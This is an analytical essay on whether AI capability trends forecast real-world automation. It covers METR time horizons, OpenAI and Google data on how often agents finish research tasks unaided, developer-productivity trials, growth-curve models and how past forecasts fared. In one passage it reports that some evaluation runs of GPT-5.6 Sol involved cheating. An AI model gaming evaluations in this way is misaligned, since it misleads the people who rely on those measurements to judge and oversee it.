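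In the September data, a task could count as a success even if a person had intervened. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention. In November, OpenAI used an updated method and reported how often agents finished the work on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

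OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with a 35% success rate on work that takes less than a day, because an agent can complete some three-day tasks and still fail most five-hour ones. But the low success rate means that OpenAI was describing the agents' best work rather than what researchers can rely on them to do.

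The November figures vary widely by type of work. OpenAI gave the rates for monitoring training runs, launching them, and writing code for the inference and serving systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* adds three broad categories for August to October, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds technical questions and building training environments.

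| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

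Coding ranks near the bottom, although models do better on coding benchmarks than on almost any others. The rates do not adjust for task length, so coding may rank low because its tasks are longer. The tasks may also be harder in ways that benchmarks leave out, since inference code has to work with a large existing system and mistakes in it are expensive. Either way, a high score on a coding benchmark is a poor guide to which parts of a programmer's job an agent can take over.

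The true rates may be somewhat lower than those in the table. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A classifier that relies on the session record could easily miss a fault that someone discovers two weeks later.

Google DeepMind released similar data with Gemini 4 Argon, its leading model, but only for a single period, so the data show a level but not a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has automated some components of AI research and development, with humans still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the process from end to end. This negative finding is fairly credible because a company has commercial reasons to claim that its AI is speeding up research. But a company also has reasons to reassure regulators, and this assessment appears in a safety report.

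### A thirty-threefold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts the two companies' data into 80% horizons and compares them with benchmark-based estimates derived from ECI scores. He gets about nine minutes for Google. For OpenAI he gets 16 minutes, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

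| Company | 80% horizon on real tasks | Benchmark estimate divided by real horizon | Implied benchmark estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 min (adjusted) | 33 | 8.8 hours |
| Google | 9 min | 41 | 6.2 hours |

The benchmark side of the comparison is an estimate based on Naam's rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's real-work figure and 27 times Google's. The models that OpenAI's staff were using in October were newer, so their horizons on METR's suite would probably be longer, but nobody has measured how much longer. It is safer to say that the gap at 80% is at least fifteenfold than that it is exactly 33-fold.

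Google's lower figure may partly reflect a weaker model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report, thezvi calls Argon a substantial advance for Google but still prefers the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. The companies may also sort tasks and judge success differently, so the gap between nine and 16 minutes means little by itself.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real work doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark estimate in about 20 months. The 41-fold gap for Google is 5.4 doublings, or just over 21 months. A delay of this size would move a forecast of 2028 to 2029 or 2030, which is still too soon if society needs decades to prepare.

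Naam argues that real-work horizons are growing more slowly than this. The table below projects growth from OpenAI's 16 minutes at three possible doubling times. The benchmark estimate starts at 8.8 hours and would reach a working month (167 hours) after 17 months if it keeps doubling every four months.

| Doubling time on real work | Reaches 8.8 hours after | Reaches one working month after | Delay relative to the benchmark estimate |
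|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 months | 37 months | 20 months |
| 8 months | 40 months | 74 months | 57 months |
| 12 months | 61 months | 111 months | 94 months |

If growth on real work is half as fast, the delay nearly triples, because the lower rate applies to all the growth still needed as well as to the present gap. The gap would also widen from 33-fold to more than 90-fold within a year. The growth rate on real work therefore matters much more to a forecaster than the size of the gap in October 2026.

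Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check, which places each group of tasks at its middle length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours for the two-to-four-hour group and 5.7 hours for the longer group) and draws METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month.

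| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | about 19 months |

Naam appears to be right at 80% success, where the horizon barely moved in seven months. At 50% success, the horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's benchmark trend. The results differ because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This made the October curve flatter, so extending it down to 15-minute tasks shows little gain in reliability. The same thing happened on METR's original suite in 2025.

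This check uses only two points per month, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. The October value matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since he adjusted his figure for faulty requests and this calculation does not. The 50% figures are more trustworthy because they lie closer to the data. Based on them, whether the gap is widening seems to depend heavily on the success rate one chooses. A forecaster who thinks research agents must be reliable has good reason to follow Naam, while one who thinks people can easily check the work and discard failures should probably give more weight to the 50% trend.

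Both forecasters rely on evidence from very few companies. Naam points out that Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality, although the company makes some of the strongest claims about how soon AI will speed up its own development.

### What might explain the gap

Newcomers work more slowly than experts, which could account for most of the gap. On METR's own software, its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to someone who knows the company's code, 16 minutes of OpenAI work corresponds to 80 minutes to almost five hours on METR's scale.

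| Ratio of newcomer's time to expert's time | Part of the 33-fold gap that remains | Delay at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6-fold | 11 months |
| 10 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| 18 | 1.8-fold | 3–4 months |

Naam accepts a ratio of up to ten and notes that his gaps are larger. After such a correction, though, the unexplained part of the OpenAI gap is little more than threefold, which is within the uncertainty of METR's own 80% horizons.

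Correcting for expertise reconciles the two measurements, but it does not make the agents better at the job. A company that wants to replace its experienced staff needs agents that can do what those people do in an hour, however long contractors would take. Whether a forecast has to change depends on how the forecaster chose the threshold. Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* forecasters knew workplace times could be much shorter when they used METR's task lengths. A forecaster who sets the threshold at a year of work on METR's scale because of this problem has already allowed for at least part of the gap, and adding another 20 months to the forecast would count that part twice.

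Researchers' choices about what to delegate can also distort the trend in either direction. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, and nine in ten of the tasks it receives are routine. Its overall success rate is 74%. Six months later it succeeds at 90% of routine tasks and 40% of difficult ones, and researchers trust it enough to make half their requests difficult. Its overall rate has fallen to 65%, although it has improved at both kinds of work. OpenAI found in September that staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Sorting by task length removes part of this effect, but three-hour tasks can still range from routine to very hard.

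The opposite distortion is just as possible, because people learn what agents are good at and hand over more of it. OpenAI warns that changes in the mix of tasks may account for some of the improvement it reports. It also found that use of agents grew notably between January and August for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work where they later had their highest success rates. If the agents' ability stayed fixed, replacing 39% of a group of inference-code tasks with monitoring would raise the group's success rate from 25% to 46%. The real change in the mix was surely smaller, so it probably explains only part of the rise from 23% to 46%.

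Ambiguous requests shorten time horizons measured at high success rates far more than those measured at low ones. If one request in ten is impossible as written, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, this shortens the measured 80% horizon by a factor of almost 3, compared with a test where every request is possible, and the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.4. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%.

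Naam has adjusted the OpenAI figure for requests like these, and he finds that the uncertainty does not change his conclusions much. Removing impossible requests gives a better estimate of the model's ability, but the horizon should arguably also reflect how a model handles vague instructions, which are a normal part of work. A human colleague would ask what the other person meant. An agent that guesses wrongly and works for six hours on the guess has failed at part of the job. METR's suite contains no such requests, so models cannot lose points there for failing to ask.

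### Whether programmers work faster

Success rates do not reveal how much time an agent saves. If a person would need time *T* for a task, the agent's work is usable with probability *p*, and the person spends time *c* on instructions and checking, the expected human time is

$$c+(1-p)\,T$$

The agent saves time only if *c* is less than *pT*. At OpenAI's October success rate of 46%, a person breaks even on a three-hour task when instructions and checks take 83 minutes. If they take half an hour, the person spends about two hours instead of three. With the same half hour and an 80% success rate, the person spends 66 minutes. An unreliable agent can therefore be very useful if its mistakes are easy to spot. Having to read every line can cancel out the time that even a fairly reliable agent would save.

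METR ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025 to measure how AI tools affected the speed of experienced programmers. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects that most of them had contributed to for years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. AI increased their time by 19%, yet afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

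The trial was a hard test for AI because the developers knew their projects so well that help could save them little time, while reading imperfect code could slow them down a lot. It is still strong evidence against relying on programmers' own estimates of their speed. The models had 50% time horizons of up to about an hour on METR's suite, so a model could score impressively on the benchmark and still make skilled people slower.

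In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up study it had started later in 2025. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast, while newly recruited developers took 4% less. Neither result is precise enough to rule out no effect. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models probably speed developers up materially, because the study's flaws tend to make the benefit look smaller. Some developers declined to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it.

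Many developers also now run several agents at once. If someone starts three tasks in the morning and finishes them all by evening, there is no good way to say how long each one took. METR therefore considers its trial design unreliable and is looking for other methods, such as analysing records of agent sessions. The design had been researchers' best tool for measuring speed-up, and it became unreliable just as AI seems to have gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up.

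OpenAI's staff behave as if agents save them time. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, though the company does not pay list price for its own models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes a survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. The METR trial is a reason to be careful with such opinions, but an almost unanimous preference is harder to dismiss than an estimate that AI saves 20% of one's time.

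The gains seem to shrink at each step from an agent's activity to a finished product. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that agent output for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December, while code shipped per contributor was several times its level before 2025. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power. On the company's internal version of the ECI, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the industry since late 2024. OpenAI warns that lines of code are easy to count but are a weak measure of research progress.

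### Paid professional work

Two studies from autumn 2025 tested AI on paid professional work and gave very different impressions. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) used tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which took an expert about seven hours on average and mostly required a document, a spreadsheet or slides. Other experts compared AI and human work without knowing which was which. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons.

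*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents on 240 complete projects from freelancers, such as architectural plans, animated videos and small games. The average project had taken the freelancer 29 hours. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the human's. The best agent, Manus, met that standard in 2.5% of the projects.

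The projects in *Remote Labor Index* were about four times as long as the tasks in *GDPval*. On curves as steep as METR's usually are, those two doublings in length would reduce a success rate of 48% to between 20 and 30%, so length does not come close to explaining a result of 2.5%. The kind of work is a more likely explanation. In *GDPval*, the model received a precise brief with all the background files and produced one item, usually text and numbers. The freelance projects required it to work with images, sound and three-dimensional models, and to deliver a set of files that worked together.

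Models have improved so much since autumn 2025 that neither figure describes what they can do now, but the difference between the two still matters to anyone extending a benchmark trend to the wider economy. Both studies used real professional work and human judges, so they avoid the most obvious faults of automatically scored tests. Yet a reader of *GDPval* could have concluded that AI was level with professionals in the same season that it failed nearly every freelance project in the other study. Marcus expects recent progress to carry over best to fields like coding and mathematics, where a computer can formally check the results. Whether a client will approve a building plan or an animation is about as hard to check formally as anything in paid computer work.

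## Whether the trends will continue

Premise 3 is that the curves will keep rising at their present pace or faster. Past scores alone could not establish this even if today's tests matched real work perfectly, because curves that fit the same scores can diverge widely afterward. Forecasters therefore also examine what has driven the growth and how accurate earlier extrapolations were.

### Exponential and S-shaped growth

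Forecasters compare the exponential with two other shapes. On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, starts out like an exponential, bends at an inflection point halfway to its ceiling, and then flattens.

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential curve because it explained at least 96% of the variation in their data with only two parameters. They had data on only 12 leading models, and a more flexible curve can easily fit noise in so few points. METR also rejects a sigmoid because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small differences in data from the early part of the curve lead to very different estimates of where it will level off.

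The lack of a visible slowdown is weaker evidence that growth will continue than it may seem. A sigmoid's growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If time horizons followed a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 hours, growth at 12 hours would still be at 88% of its original rate, and a doubling time of four months would have lengthened to about four and a half. METR's data are too noisy to reveal such a small change. They can rule out a ceiling close to the present horizon, but not one ten times higher.

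Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (preprint, 9 February 2026) that a plateau fits the record about as well as continued growth. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth was already slowing when the preprint appeared. The sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes (mean squared error 27), and METR's exponential by about 18 minutes (mean squared error 340).

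Measuring errors in minutes favours whichever curve fits the newest models. Predicting twice GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes adds only 29 to the sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by 15% adds more than 400. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so a twofold miss counts equally at any length. The exponential's main strength is that it holds from seconds to hours, and measuring errors in minutes gives little weight to this.

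The preprint's second model is more interesting because it proposes a cause. It treats a model's horizon *h* as the product of two technologies:

$$h=\gamma_1\,b(t)\,\bigl[1+\gamma_2\,r(t)\bigr]$$

Here *b* is the ability of the base model at release date *t*, *r* is the added effect of training it to reason, and the two *γ*s set their weights. Both *b* and *r* follow sigmoids, and *r* applies only to reasoning models. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids grows exponentially at first, slows as each technology matures, and levels off after the last one. On this account, the trend has looked exponential because reasoning arrived as gains from base models were slowing, and it will end unless another breakthrough of similar size follows.

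The preprint offers little statistical support for this model over an exponential one. Making both parts exponential instead of sigmoid raised the error from 204 to 2,875. But METR's curve is a special case of that exponential version, with *γ*₂ set to zero, and its error is only 340. The error of 2,875 must therefore come mostly from the fitting method, which matched successes and failures on individual tasks instead of horizons. The preprint acknowledges that this makes its comparisons unfair.

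Later measurements have refuted the simple sigmoid. Its inflection point falls between the releases of o3 (94 minutes) and GPT-5 (138 minutes), so the curve was near 115 minutes then and levels off at about twice that, or roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling in December 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite. METR published its 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on the preprint. That figure comes from TH1.1, which gives recent models longer horizons, but raising the ceiling by 55% to allow for this would bring it to only about six hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours, the lowest of which counts all runs with cheating as failures.

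The two-part model is harder to test. It stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, so it was compatible with rapid growth in the spring, but not quite as rapid as what occurred, since Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview exceeded the long-run trend. METR's old suite cannot measure what happened after July. METR released its new suite in November, and the finding that some abilities are still improving exponentially is evidence against a general plateau, though five months is too short to rule out a gradual one.

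Some evidence also points against an early plateau in base ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of tasks a model can do without a chain of thought (CoT), that is, without writing out its reasoning before it answers. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They put GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is uncertain because Astra nearly saturates their tasks, and the full range is 8 minutes to an hour. Training a model to reason may also improve its immediate answers, so base ability may account for only part of the gain. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with base ability having flattened since 2024.

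The sigmoid's failure does not refute the broader idea that growth depends on a succession of new methods, because someone can always fit a new S-curve with a later inflection point. The ECI has also risen faster since reasoning models appeared, which suggests that much of the trend depends on particular inventions. But two major sources of growth, larger base models and reasoning, are too few to show how regularly new ones emerge.

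### Reasons for faster growth

Kwa and colleagues argue on logical grounds that growth will eventually be faster than exponential. An AI that could complete every task human experts can, however long, would have an infinite horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend would have to steepen before such an AI arrived. The argument depends on the assumption that such an AI is coming, and it provides no date.

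Cotra gives a more practical reason on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Several people cannot usefully split the work of fixing one bug, because each action depends on the last. A month of programming is easier to divide, and nearly all projects that take years are already split into smaller pieces. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects, with some copies planning and others carrying out the parts. The time horizon would then rise sharply without a matching rise in underlying skill. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

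Ryan Greenblatt accepts a version of this argument but expects the effect to come later. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he argues that people need extra skills to move from tasks that take a day or a week to tasks that take several months, but few new skills for tasks longer than that. He gives a 10 to 15% chance that this effect will double the pace before models can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, and he estimates Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%.

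Faster-than-exponential growth is hard to tell from exponential growth in early data. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, but after the first year it is only 1.3 times as long as if every doubling had taken four months. That difference is well within METR's error for a single model.

### Compounding errors

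If a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it, small gains in accuracy produce large gains in length. Let *ε* be the chance of failure at each step, independent of the others. A model completes *n* steps with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, so the length it completes half the time is

$$n_{50}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

| Failure rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
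|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task it can complete half the time, though the same gain would look trivial on an ordinary test. If developers halve the error rate, *ε*, at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially. The growth stops if the error rate reaches a floor. With a floor of 0.1%, for example, no model could complete tasks longer than 693 steps at least half the time. Models increasingly correct their own mistakes, so *ε* is best understood as the rate of mistakes they fail to correct.

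Ord's half-life model makes the same assumption for time instead of steps. Given Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. Even if METR's choice of curve made its estimate half the true figure, the true figure would be only 54 minutes, so a single constant risk across all tasks does not fit the measurements.

Experiments that lengthen the same kind of task support the mechanism better. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers 10,664 attempts, a constant failure rate per step described the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical task length, and then their success rate collapsed. The rate of decline depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model.

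These differences between tasks can explain METR's low 80% horizon. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like Opus 4.5's can arise even if the risk of failure is constant within every task, as long as it differs between tasks. For example, if 60% of tasks have a half-life of about 18 hours and 40% have one of 29 minutes, overall success is 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, which matches METR's measurements. The test therefore rules out a single risk shared by all tasks, but it doesn't rule out compounding errors.

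A mixture of this kind gives less reason to expect steady growth. If developers fixed a weakness so that only 30% of tasks were of the harder kind, the 50% horizon would rise from 289 to about 530 minutes, even though the error rate on each kind stayed the same. Horizons could then grow in jumps as developers fix particular weaknesses, and the mathematics does not imply that those jumps would come at regular intervals.

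Zhao also disputes a newer view, which Ord adopted in 2026, that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. A horizon curve cannot show this, because agents may fail early on the tasks that are hard for them. Repeated runs on the same task are more informative. In the example above, two runs on a 289-minute task would both succeed 42% of the time, compared with 25% if all tasks of that length were equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

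For five leading models on METR's original suite, Zhao finds that repeated runs agree more often than they would if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, even if tasks differ. The risk may rise as a task goes on, or the time a task takes humans may be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. On TH1.1, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Compounding errors probably limit agents on many tasks, but their role in producing METR's regular trend is unproven.

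### Computing power, training methods and money

Developers have improved models by using more computing power and by using it more efficiently. Kwa and colleagues note that the computing power used to train leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025, doubling every six to ten months. Wiblin cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year.

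That pace requires enormous increases in spending, chip production and electricity. Suppose chips deliver 40% more computation per dollar and per watt each year. Spending and power use would still have to grow about 2.3-fold a year, or roughly thirtyfold in four years. A company spending $50 billion this year would by then be spending $1.5 trillion, and one using a gigawatt of power would need thirty. Companies may manage the first few increases, but sustaining them would take money, chips and power plants on a scale that no industry has needed before. In 2025, Greenblatt expected growth in computing power to start slowing in about four years.

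How much this would slow the curves depends on how much of the growth comes from better software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that splits annual capability growth into 0.30 units from software and 0.27 from computing power. If computing power's contribution halved and software's stayed the same, total growth would fall by about a quarter, and a four-month doubling time would lengthen to just over five months. If computing power stopped growing, the doubling time would be between seven and eight months. The slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better software.

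Progress in 2025 seems to have depended little on larger individual training runs. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that no leading company had yet trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though this is very uncertain because companies disclose so little. It also estimates that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably all came from the same base model. The longest time horizon METR measured rose about fivefold over the same period.

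Much of that growth probably came from reinforcement learning, which began as a small share of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total computing power. The main argument for a coming slowdown is that reinforcement learning cannot keep outgrowing the total. If it started at 1% of training compute and grew tenfold a year while the total grew 3.3-fold, it would take up the whole total in just over four years, and could then grow only as fast as the total.

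| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training compute | 1% | 3% | 9% | 28% | 84% |

After the fourth year, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the budget. If reinforcement learning caused the recent acceleration, time horizons should then go back to doubling about every seven months, as they did earlier. Returns may also diminish before then, because repeated training on one base model uses up the easier gains first. Kwa and colleagues recognised in 2025 that training models to act as agents might give only a one-time boost, though they thought such training was more likely to raise the growth rate than to lower it.

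A slowdown would delay distant milestones more than near ones. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubled every four months until the end of the year and every seven months after that, it would reach a month of work about three months later than if the four-month pace had continued, and a year of work about 14 months later.

There was no sign of this slowdown by mid-2026. The best ECI score had followed a straight line since September 2024, and OpenAI's internal models were improving slightly faster than the industry average. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic version, in which the gains from reinforcement learning have already run out. It does not rule out a slowdown in 2027, since the share can rise for years before it becomes a limit.

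Developers could also have lengthened horizons by letting models use more computing power on each task. That would limit further growth, because nobody would pay more for an AI than for a person to do the same work. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged at $143.61 an hour, which left plenty of room to spend more. If each doubling of the horizon quadrupled the cost of a run, AI's cost relative to a person's would double each time, and a model that started at a tenth of the human cost would lose its price advantage after just over three doublings.

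Costs do not seem to have risen like that. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network at less than half its predecessor's cost, and GPT-6 Astra's long horizon without written reasoning suggests that models improve even when they cannot think for longer. Anders Cairns Woodruff, in an essay that Wiblin cites, argues that the gains have not come from AI getting more expensive. The daily bill for OpenAI researchers' rapidly growing use of agents did quadruple at list prices between August and October 2026, but that could be because they gave agents more work, even as each task got cheaper.

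### How earlier extrapolations did

Within a year, time horizons had risen above METR's long-run trend. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour on TH1.1. At the trend's doubling time of 207 days, the horizon would have been a little over three hours when Opus 4.6 came out, but METR measured 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues had warned that the faster trend among recent models might continue, but they had only seven models to judge it by and gave it little weight.

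In 2025, Greenblatt first overestimated AI progress and then underestimated it. At the start of the year he thought very fast progress was fairly likely, perhaps including an 8-hour horizon by the summer. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes. He then cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The forecast in Redwood Research's post was that METR's horizon would double about every 170 days over the next two years.

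At that rate, GPT-5's horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on TH1.1 would have grown to about 7.5 hours by February 2026. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is 1.6 times as long and implies a doubling time of about 104 days. Measurement error may explain part of the gap, because Opus 4.6's interval starts at 5.3 hours and several of METR's alternative calculations give about 7.5 hours. Mythos Preview's result makes it more likely that the forecast was too slow. The dates for which he gave probabilities of automated research have not yet passed.

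In Planned Obsolescence on 14 January, Cotra published a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Five weeks later, METR published its result for Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Cotra then withdrew her forecast and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

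The new guess requires a doubling about every three and a half months from Opus 4.6. It is hard to check because, by Metavert's count, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer. Cotra's January forecast that the ECI would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year has held up better. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and growth of 14 points a year from there would lead to about 170 by the end of the year.

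*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, so a year of predicted progress took roughly 18 months. That figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, largely because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted.

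The scenario's largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

For METR's 80% horizon, the scenario's accuracy depends on which of two curves one uses. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the scenario's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the originally published graph, which contained an error. The close match with the typical run may not last, because that run grows faster than exponentially and reaches a horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in spring 2026, so its successors would have had to double it every seven weeks to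 keep up.

Other forecasters also overestimated benchmark scores in 2025. In a survey at the end of 2024, respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified a year later, but the result was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. In its review of the survey, Epoch AI finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but it sees little reason for forecasters as a group to change their views much in response to the results.

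The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong forecasting records. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked them about METR's horizon and had them update a forecast from the summer of 2025. Repeating a question shows how the panel's views change before the outcome is known. The METR forecasts will be difficult to score, though, because METR's old suite could no longer measure the best models by the time the institute published the results in June.

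| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, from February 2025 | About 3 h by February 2026 | About 12 h | Too slow, nearly fourfold |
| Greenblatt's 170-day doubling, from August 2025 | About 7.5 h by February 2026 | About 12 h | Too slow, 1.6-fold |
| Cotra's median, January 2026 | 24 h by December 2026 | Withdrawn for a guess of over 100 h | Too slow, at least fourfold by her later guess |
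| Horizon without written reasoning | 7 min by 2028 | 15–40 min in September 2026 | Too slow, two- to sixfold, and over a year early |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast, by 10.5 points |
| Survey, SWE-bench Verified | 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% | Too fast, by 7 points |
| *AI 2027*, all measures in 2025 | Scenario's pace | About 65% of it | Too fast, by about half |

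Forecasters mostly overestimated scores that cannot exceed 100% and underestimated horizons and revenue, which have no maximum. This pattern is partly due to the measures themselves, because scores rise slowly as they approach their maximum. The errors are also far from independent, since three of the four horizon forecasts look too slow largely because of one model, Opus 4.6, whose true horizon METR could not estimate to within a factor of ten.

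## Whether lagging abilities hold back the whole

The milestone might not arrive even if every measured curve keeps rising, because jobs also need abilities that none of the curves measure. Premise 4 is that these abilities will not hold back AI's overall progress. This can be true even if they lag behind the best ones, because a lagging ability matters little if a job hardly uses it, people can work around it, or it soon catches up.

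### Fast parts and a slow whole

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster. That share now takes *f*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *f*. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors when some of its steps have to run one after another.

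If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, so it is about 9 times as fast. If AI does half the work instantly, the other half still takes as long as before, and the project is only twice as fast.

| Share of the work accelerated | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
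| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

A job moves right in this table when a model gets faster at work it already does, and down when a model takes over a new kind of work. If AI accelerates only half the job, making that half 100 times faster instead of 10 barely speeds up the whole job, so a measure of one ability can rise for years with little effect on the whole.

In the 90% case, the tenth of the work that AI cannot speed up takes 92% of the remaining time, so employees spend nearly the whole day on what used to be a small part of their job. Checking the AI's output adds to this slow part. If checks take 5% of the original time, the speed-up falls from 9.2 times to 6.3 times.

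Agent output at OpenAI rose 124-fold, but the amount of code shipped rose much less, which fits this pattern. The comparison is loose because the two figures have different starting dates and agents may write a lot of code that nobody uses. But a gap this large would be odd if writing code were most of the work of shipping it.

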